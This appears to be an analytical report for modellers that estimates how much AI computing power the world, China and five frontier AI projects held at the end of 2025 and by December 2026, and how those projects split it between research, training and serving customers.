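Google leads because of its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e for the TPUs. The last row includes CoreWeave and other specialist cloud companies, SpaceX's AI division, research laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the United States.

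Some of these holdings are easier to estimate than others. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, which was reasonable through 2025 but is less so in 2026, when Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to Anthropic and others. Nvidia's and AMD's chips go to many buyers, so Epoch AI divides them using company statements and analysts' estimates. For AMD, it applied a 2024 split to 2025.

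Mistakes in assigning chips to owners can also distort the total. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The error had added about a million H100e, or 5% of the world stock.

Ownership is a poor indicator of which project uses the chips. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic own almost nothing by this measure, although each used more than a million H100e at the end of 2025. For a simulation, the table is most useful for questions about control, such as what would happen if a cloud company or its government cut off a customer.

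### China and the chips that are hard to see

The figure of just over 5% covers chips that companies in mainland China bought through official channels, including Chinese-made chips. It leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Huawei is the largest domestic supplier. Since American export controls tightened, it has also overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Estimates of its production in 2025 vary widely. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and the analysts at Bernstein both gave figures for Huawei's two main chips, the 910B and the more powerful 910C. Bloomberg reported only the 910C, and the US Commerce Department gave a single total. At Epoch AI's conversion rates of about 0.35 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C, the estimates compare as follows:

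| Estimate for 2025 | 910B chips | 910C chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | 230,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 70,000 to 155,000 |

Epoch AI relied mainly on SemiAnalysis because its work is much more detailed. It suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Both judgements seem sensible, but Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e looks too narrow, since a serious estimate like Bernstein's falls outside it. Cambricon is much smaller; its annual report implies sales of about 110,000 Siyuan 590 chips in 2025, or about 29,000 H100e.

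Smuggling leaves less evidence. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, cited by Epoch AI, estimated with significant uncertainty that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Reports for 2025 describe shipments worth several billion dollars, or at least tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI has included smuggled chips as a separate, optional category since April 2026. It thinks smuggling is unlikely to involve the millions of chips that China would need to come close to the American cloud companies' computing power.

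Customs records give a higher figure for China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. These shares measure where chips are rather than who owns them, so they don't contradict the lower figure. If China had between 5% and 10% of a stock of 20 million H100e, it had between 1 and 2 million at the end of 2025. Even 2 million is less than half of what Google owned. Neither estimate includes computing power rented abroad.

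Some data centres may also be undeclared. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is generally opaque. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

A hidden site still needs chips. If they came from Nvidia or another foreign maker, the world sales total already includes them, even if Epoch AI has assigned them to the wrong owner. Only unreported domestic production would add to the total. A modeller interested in a secret Chinese project could therefore vary the project's share of the 1 to 2 million H100e and, separately, how many more chips Huawei might have made than analysts believe. The known Chinese sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia,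 has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### How long can the leading companies outgrow everyone else?

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world stock tripled in 2025. Anthropic was probably growing even faster. The two companies together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its output. They could also take over chips already in use, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e.

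Epoch AI illustrates how long this could last. Suppose two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples. Each year their share is then multiplied by 4/3, so after *t* years it is

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

| Years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of world computing power | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

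If the companies' computing power keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share will double from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and reach 100% after 5.6 years. They cannot use more chips than exist, so by then either their growth must have slowed to the world's rate or the world's growth must have risen to theirs.

The change would probably come sooner, because the two companies are unlikely to obtain all of the world's computing power. Google and Meta need chips for search, advertising and their own AI models, and long contracts already commit much of the cloud companies' capacity. If the two companies could obtain at most 60% of the world's computing power, they would reach that limit in 3.8 years. Slower world growth would also make the change come sooner. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales, and the two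 companies' computing power still quadruples each year, their share would double in a year and a half and reach 100% in less than three and a half years.

The AI industry would have to spend about three times as much every year to quadruple the computing power it adds annually. Chips also become more cost-effective, but only by about 30% a year. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. After two years of such growth, it would exceed $9 trillion a year, about 9% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI itself dramatically speeds up economic growth.

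Growth also faces more immediate obstacles. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* says advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory) and high-bandwidth memory were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. As of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by the five big American companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow to spend more, but not enough to triple their spending every year.

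A slowdown in the leading companies' growth is therefore the safer default for a simulation that runs beyond about 2028. The slowdown need not be abrupt, because even if spending on chips stopped rising, the stock of computing power would keep growing for years. Each year's purchases would add to it, and newer chips would provide more computing power for the same money.

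## How much computing power does each frontier project have?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing power but only $482 million on property and equipment, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI division) use chips that their parent companies own. But the parents also need chips for advertising and other products, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers.

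Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five American projects at the end of 2025. The estimates include all chips a project could use, even if they sometimes sat idle. Epoch AI had published no newer figures for individual projects by mid-November 2026.

| Project | Main evidence for 2025 | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e (90% interval) | Growth |
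| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Disclosed power | 384,000 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | Share of Google's chips | 420,000 | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | A rival's estimate of its power | 209,000 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Share of Meta's chips | 248,000 | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Known data centres | 203,000 | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | 3.1× |

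The figures are medians. Epoch AI ran each project's calculation many times, with the uncertain inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. After small adjustments for rounding and reporting errors, Epoch AI uses 1.95 GW for 2025.

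Converting megawatts into H100e requires knowing how much power each chip needs. An H100 in a typical server accounts for 1,275 watts, and network and other equipment brings this to about 1,450. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100e with H100s or 1,210 with GB200s. At these rates, 1,950 megawatts would give OpenAI 1.3 million H100e if it had only H100s and 2.4 million if it had only GB200s.

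OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips. It mostly rents on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps its old chips and that the chips it adds each year match what Nvidia was selling shortly before. This gives an average of about 890 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.74 million H100e for 1,950 megawatts.

The weakest assumption is that OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure covers only computing equipment. If it also covers cooling and other overheads, the total could be just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives the second reading a 10% chance, because technology companies usually quote the power of the computing equipment and because that total would be surprisingly small.

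### From dollars to chips

Spending provides a separate estimate:

computing power = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, it would have reached an annual rate of about $24 billion by the end of December 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, this would pay for about 1.64 million H100e, which is also Epoch AI's median for the spending method. Its 90% interval is 1.14 to 2.41 million.

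The power and spending methods agree to within 6% for the end of 2025. This is some evidence for the estimate, because an error in the watts per chip would not affect the price per hour, but the agreement is partly luck. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly, while the spending method requires guessing both the price and how the bill rose during the year.

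Nvidia's annual report provides a weaker check. It attributes a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue to cloud services that one "AI research and deployment company" bought from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 13% of all the computing power Nvidia had sold by then.

### Anthropic and the rival's memo

Anthropic hasn't disclosed its capacity. The best figure comes from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI was estimating a competitor's capacity and had a reason to make it look small, so Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

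Anthropic rents Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips used 52% of Anthropic's power (range 35% to 70%). Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's other chips. The weighted average is about 865, and at that rate Anthropic's power would supply 1.19 million H100e.

The exact mix matters little, since raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by 15%. The weakest assumption is the 1.4 GW, because the estimate is proportional to it.

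The two sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, known as Project Rainier, allow a partial check of the model. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. The Mississippi site had another 200,000 H100e, though Anthropic may not have been its only user. The two sites probably gave Anthropic between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e. The model implies about 540,000 H100e of Trainium chips, within this range.

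But the check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI used the size of Project Rainier to choose the Trainium share. Rainier is good evidence that Anthropic had at least half a million H100e, though it provides no evidence about the Nvidia chips and TPUs that make up more than half of the estimate.

### Why do power and spending disagree about Anthropic?

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. Yet its power at the end of the year was about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests this may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, its chips are cheaper or less efficient, or the two companies did their accounts differently.

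Anthropic has since published figures that support the first explanation, in a prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, its compute and infrastructure cost $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If the reported total of $6.8 billion for 2025 is right, the second half of that year cost about $4.5 billion, nearly twice as much as the first.

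Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter, so spending at the end of 2025 was probably running at about $12 billion a year, or half of OpenAI's rate. The difference in timing explains only part of the gap between the two companies.

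The difference in chips also narrows the gap. Trainium2 chips do less work per watt, so with 75% of OpenAI's power, Anthropic has only 68% of its computing power. To get that for half the money, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.15 per H100e-hour when OpenAI paid about $1.60. That is plausible because Anthropic rents so many Amazon and Google chips. SemiAnalysis, for example, estimates that an hour on Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less to provide than an hour on a GB200 of similar speed.

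If Anthropic paid as much per H100e as OpenAI, its spending would have bought only about 860,000 H100e, which is near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. This suggests that Anthropic's true figure is more likely below 1.19 million than above it. The prospectus may also count some infrastructure costs that the earlier press reports left out.

Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it used spending instead. Some of the 5.7-fold growth in the first table could come from this change of method.

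### A share of the parent's chips

For DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, Epoch AI starts with the parent company's chips, removes those not yet installed, and multiplies the rest by the laboratory's share. The medians are:

| Step | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips the parent owned | 4.98 million H100e | 2.31 million H100e |
| Share in operation | 69% | 74% |
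| Working chips | 3.42 million H100e | 1.72 million H100e |
| Laboratory's share (90% interval) | 46% (32–67%) | 52% (33–81%) |
| Laboratory's part of the parent's chips | 1.58 million H100e | 0.89 million H100e |
| Chips rented from other companies | – | 0.09 million H100e |
| Result | 1.58 million H100e | 1.00 million H100e |

Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepMind has about 46% of Google's machine-learning compute. Google's finance chief has said that about half of this compute goes to Google Cloud, without specifying whether that is a share of power, money or chip speed. Epoch AI attributes to DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, which includes the compute that runs Gemini models for business customers, and 57% of the internal half.

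The 57% internal share is the weakest assumption. With the cloud figure unchanged, an internal share of 40% would give DeepMind 1.3 million H100e, and 81% would give it 2.0 million. One argument for a high share is that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a cost category that is mostly shared AI research. That is close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on all its research and development, and DeepMind probably gets more computing power per dollar because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin.

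SemiAnalysis goes further and estimates that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40% of Google's computing power. This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement. Training falls in the internal half, so only 10% of the total would remain for search, advertising, maps, self-driving cars and consumer use of Gemini. Epoch AI's intermediate figure seems a fair compromise, but the evidence is limited.

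Meta discloses even less. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would support its core business, but capital spending covers buildings and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the spending went to AI, Meta's statement could be true even if only 30% of that AI spending went to advertising and recommendations. Industry analysts on a podcast estimated that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's AI chips in mid-2025. Later that year, Mark Zuckerberg promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI calls its range of 33% to 80% rough and "vibe-sy", and it is the weakest part of the Meta estimate.

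Meta's rented chips are a small part of the total because its contracts had barely started. One agreement with CoreWeave is worth about $2.3 billion a year at full size. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had about $2 billion of revenue, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each contributed more than 10% of it. Meta therefore paid CoreWeave at most about $200 million that quarter, about a third of the full rate.

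### Counting SpaceXAI's data centres

The computing power of SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, is the easiest to estimate because most of it was at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwell chips, or about 276,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented chips.

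These add up to 615,000 H100e, the same median Epoch AI gave when it launched the explorer. Epoch's methodology page gives 635,000, the figure in the first table, because that estimate includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running. The weakest assumption is how much of that phase was ready by New Year, but it matters far less than the guesses about Google and Meta.

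### How firm is the ranking?

The estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to show which had more computing power. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the published intervals imply roughly a 60% chance that OpenAI had more. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, even though their intervals overlap, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025. Epoch AI also thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

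The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is between 38% and 51% of the world's working AI chips, depending on the installation lag. A simulation that uses the top of every interval would give the projects 8.9 million H100e, or up to 74% of the working chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that the true share was below half, so the modeller should not set all five estimates high at once.

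### Which chips count?

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic pays for the chips involved and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total. They made up about 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, and recorded only 20% of the revenue, so OpenAI's total probably leaves them out. Including them could raise that total by up to about 25%, to nearly 2.2 million H100e.

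The published figures for the two companies are therefore not quite comparable. By those figures, Anthropic had 68% as much computing power as OpenAI. It would have had about 55% if both totals included the chips used for cloud-served models, and about 61% if both left them out. Leaving them out is better for a simulation of AI research, because a developer may not be able to switch these chips from serving customers to running experiments.

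Advertising creates a larger problem. The systems that choose posts and advertisements on Meta's sites are large transformers, the type of neural network also used in chatbots, and Meta trains them on thousands of chips. If a modeller counted all of Meta's working chips, Meta would have about 1.8 million H100e, level with OpenAI. The boundary of the frontier project is also unclear at Google, where some of DeepMind's research supports search and other ordinary products.

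For most simulations, it is best to give a laboratory only its own share of its parent company's chips and treat the rest as a reserve. Unlike OpenAI, Meta has such a reserve. It could move chips from advertising to its laboratory without buying or renting any, but this would put some of its $200 billion a year in advertising revenue at risk.

Since May 2026, modellers have also had to account for rivals renting computing power from each other. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, and Google has agreed to rent about 110,000 SpaceX chips (280,000 H100e) starting in October 2026. Modellers should count these chips under the company that uses them and subtract them from SpaceXAI's total. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 did not need this adjustment because the rentals had not started.

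These contracts also make spending a less reliable guide to computing power. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour, nearly three times the price OpenAI appears to have paid at the end of 2025. An analyst who applied the 2025 price to Google's contract would overestimate the number of chips it covers by a factor of almost three.

### From the end of 2025 to December 2026

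A simulation that starts on 1 December 2026 needs figures 11 months newer than these. For OpenAI, the best evidence is a plan described by its president, Greg Brockman, who testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If its spending grew steadily, it would reach an annual rate of about $83 billion by the end of December. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, this would pay for 5.9 million H100e. But Epoch AI noted in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% during the year. If all of OpenAI's chips cost that much more, the same money would pay for only 4.6 million H100e.

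Outside forecasters quoted by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If OpenAI added only Blackwell chips, this would give it 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. Anthropic, with its mix of chips, would have roughly 4.8 to 5.8 million. To reach those totals, the two companies would have needed about 40% of all AI computing power that came into service in 2026, compared with about a quarter in 2025. That is possible, but the lower ends of these ranges look more likely.

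Anthropic's prospectus gives neither gigawatts nor chip numbers, so outsiders have to estimate its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus gained about 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026, and Colossus 1 provided another 280,000 from May. With the 1.19 million Anthropic had at the end of 2025, the total was about 1.7 million by the middle of 2026. Spending gives a similar figure. The $5.6 billion Anthropic spent in the second quarter would pay for 1.6 million H100e at OpenAI's 2025 price, or 2.2 million at the lower price Anthropic seems to have paid.

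SpaceX has since agreed to provide much more. The monthly payment rose from $1.25 billion in the June terms to about $3.1 billion at full delivery in the October terms, according to a comparison of the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At the price Google pays, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 0.9 million H100e, a total that includes Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expected to have all of it in December. Anthropic would then have had at least 2.3 million H100e, plus the other chips it added in the second half of the year, including some of the TPUs it leases from Broadcom.

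SpaceX's computing capacity grew from 0.4 GW to 1.4 GW in the year to the end of June, according to a company filing cited in Heffernan's investment commentary, *SpaceX*. The commentary also quotes a post in which Elon Musk counted the chips at both sites on 25 September. They came to about 1.7 million H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rates. Musk expected three more batches of 220,000 chips to be fully operational, the first within a week, the second in November and, "if we get lucky", the third by late December. Each batch would add about 560,000 H100e.

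On that schedule, SpaceX would have had 2.8 million H100e on 1 December and 3.3 million at the end of the year. Epoch AI's forecast is far lower, at about 1.8 million H100e for Colossus 2 by early 2027, or roughly 2.1 million with Colossus 1. Musk said the chips in his September count were already in place, but the later batches were still plans. Customers' contracts could take about 1.3 million H100e of SpaceX's total, leaving SpaceXAI with between 0.4 million, if none of the new batches were working, and 1.5 million, if the October and November batches were.

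There is no comparable evidence for DeepMind or Meta's laboratory. The simplest assumption is that each kept its share of the world's working chips, which grew about 2.4-fold between the end of 2025 and 1 December 2026. These assumptions give the following starting ranges:

| Project | End of 2025, million H100e | 1 December 2026, million H100e | Basis for the newer range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
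| OpenAI | 1.74 | 4–6 | Planned spending and power forecasts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 2.4–6.1 | Constant share of the world's working chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 2.5–5 | Known additions (low) and power forecasts (high) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 1.5–3.9 | Constant share of the world's working chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.4–1.5 | Musk's chip counts minus rentals |

The newer ranges are rough estimates, not 90% intervals. OpenAI probably has the most computing power, but DeepMind could have more. SpaceXAI may have less than a year earlier, even though SpaceX owns several times as much, because SpaceX now rents so much to others.

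### Promised capacity

Companies announce far more computing power than they operate. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports an August agreement for a site with more than five times the power that OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for all its data centres in 2027, so the campus's planned capacity doesn't show how much the company has now.

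A smaller agreement has clearer dates. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. According to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*, OpenAI will get access to the first chips in the first half of 2027 and to all of them by early 2028. A simulation that starts in December 2026 should therefore start with none of this capacity and add it in stages.

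Some promised capacity never arrives. In August 2026 TensorWave agreed to lease up to 650 megawatts at a planned campus in Texas. ServerNews reports that the deal ended after the two sides missed the deadline for completing it, leaving the developer without a tenant.

Anthropic's computing commitments are the best documented, but estimates of their total differ widely. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade and a MarketWatch figure of up to $807 billion, which includes spending that Anthropic may never have to make. The company left its own total blank in the first version of the prospectus.

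None of these sums can be converted into a number of chips on a particular date, because some contracts run into the 2030s and many start slowly. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything, nearly five times what Anthropic was paying in the second quarter of 2026.

Many of the promises also have conditions. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments as conditional. Some depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, and others allow one side to cancel. Anthropic expected to spend only $4.3 billion of this amount before the end of September 2027.

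Anthropic's accounts are a better guide to its working capacity than its contracts, because it records computing expenses only when the computing power becomes available. Its quarterly compute expense therefore follows the number of chips it can use, though the expense also rises when Anthropic pays more per chip.

Anthropic could also lose computing power that is already running. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their two agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first and March 2027 for the second. Anthropic could lose the chips under the first agreement by early April and those under the second by the end of May. If the agreements cover about 0.9 million H100e, that would be between a fifth and a third of Anthropic's starting computing power. More Broadcom TPUs and its first AMD chips are due in 2027, but they may not arrive in time to replace the lost chips.

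## What do the projects use their computing power for?

Two projects with a million H100e each can progress at very different speeds, depending on what they run. Experiments improve a project's methods. A final training run uses those methods to produce the more capable model that the company releases, but only months later. Some chips run existing models to write training data for the next one. Others run models for the company's own staff, which adds research labour. Serving customers brings in money for more chips but does not directly improve the next model.

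A simulation that tracks only total computing power will therefore overestimate or underestimate progress whenever the share used for R&D changes. OpenAI's total grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. If its R&D share fell from 74% to 50%, as Epoch AI's estimates roughly imply, its computing power for R&D only tripled.

### How OpenAI divides its spending

OpenAI doesn't publish its compute allocation, so outsiders estimate it from reported spending. For 2024, Epoch AI used press reports on documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that the $1 billion was one of two yearly shares, so OpenAI would have used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. That would bring R&D to $5 billion, or 74% of the total compute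 cost. The share would be 80% if OpenAI spread the research cost over four years, and 69% if the $1 billion was the whole cost. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter.

Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million, which is 10% of its R&D compute spending and 7% of its total compute spending. The other $4.5 billion of R&D compute spending went to experiments, data generation, basic research and unreleased models, in unknown proportions.

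Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of their final training runs, which accounted for 23% of it at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models.

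These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because experiments waste more chip time through failed jobs and idling between jobs.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. The company's audited accounts suggest a higher share for R&D. According to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for "cost of revenue", which is mainly the cost of serving customers. R&D made up 64% of the two combined. These payments went to only one supplier, though, and may include services other than computing power.

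OpenAI's full accounts also show little sign of a sharp fall in R&D's share of spending. TechSpot reports that R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, while the cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. R&D was therefore 75% of the two combined in 2024 and 72% in 2025. These figures include staff pay, so they are weak evidence about how OpenAI used its chips. For 2025, an R&D share of about 60% of compute seems more likely than an even split, and would mean that OpenAI's R&D compute grew about 3.7-fold that year.

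### Anthropic's research share is growing

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI compiled. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* cites a somewhat higher total from the company's prospectus, $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to estimate that, in the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion and free users for at most $0.64 billion, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

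| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
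| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

By the same method, Anthropic's R&D share was about 52% in the first half of 2025. It rose to 66% a year later even though revenue grew 14-fold. The cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. The company says it had less computing power than customers wanted, so it could have served more of them by doing less research.

Anthropic also says it runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A simulation can therefore let a project move chips between research and customers within a month or so, at the cost of some revenue.

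If OpenAI uses 60% of its computing power for R&D, it would have 2.4 to 3.6 million H100e for that purpose on 1 December 2026. Anthropic would have 1.7 to 3.3 million if it uses two-thirds. The two companies are therefore probably closer in R&D compute than in total computing power. Google, Meta and SpaceX publish no comparable split for their laboratories, so a modeller has to assume an R&D share, perhaps between 50% and 75%.

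### The allocation assumed in *AI 2027*

None of these accounts separates experiments from data generation or from the internal use of models, so scenario writers have to estimate the split themselves. Dean did so for the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*, using OpenAI as his guide for 2024. The percentages below, including those for 2024, are his assumptions.

| Use of computing power (assumed) | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
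| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean's first four rows add up to 65% for 2024, not far from Epoch AI's 74% for R&D. But he gave 40% to training runs, while Epoch AI attributes only about 7% to final training runs. Much of the difference probably comes from Dean's broader definition, which isn't limited to the runs behind released models. His 4% for experiments still looks low, given how much of OpenAI's R&D spending went to something other than final runs.

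Data generation takes so much computing power because most of the output is discarded. Dean guessed that OpenAI had GPT-4o write about 500 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 2024 and kept one in sixteen. The guess also included another 5 trillion tokens from a larger model, for a total of about 35 trillion usable tokens. Chips do the same kind of work when generating this data as when serving customers.

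In the late-2027 column, AI systems do most of the research, but running them takes only 6% of the computing power. Dean kept this share low because running more AI researchers would leave too little computing power for their experiments. The late-2027 figures depend on AI progressing as fast as it does in the story, so they are a poor guide to December 2026. The 2026 column is a better guide, though a modeller should probably move some of its training share to experiments.

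### Two ways to estimate a training run

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training data, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in this calculation.

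OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep these numbers secret. The alternative is to work from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main part of training on the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanges data more slowly with other chips. They assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because producing the attempts uses chips less efficiently.

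GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows how the hardware method works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The middle of each range (the geometric mean) is about 63,000 chips and 122 days, or 10.5 million seconds. At 30% of the H100's 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run comes to

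63,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 1.05 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

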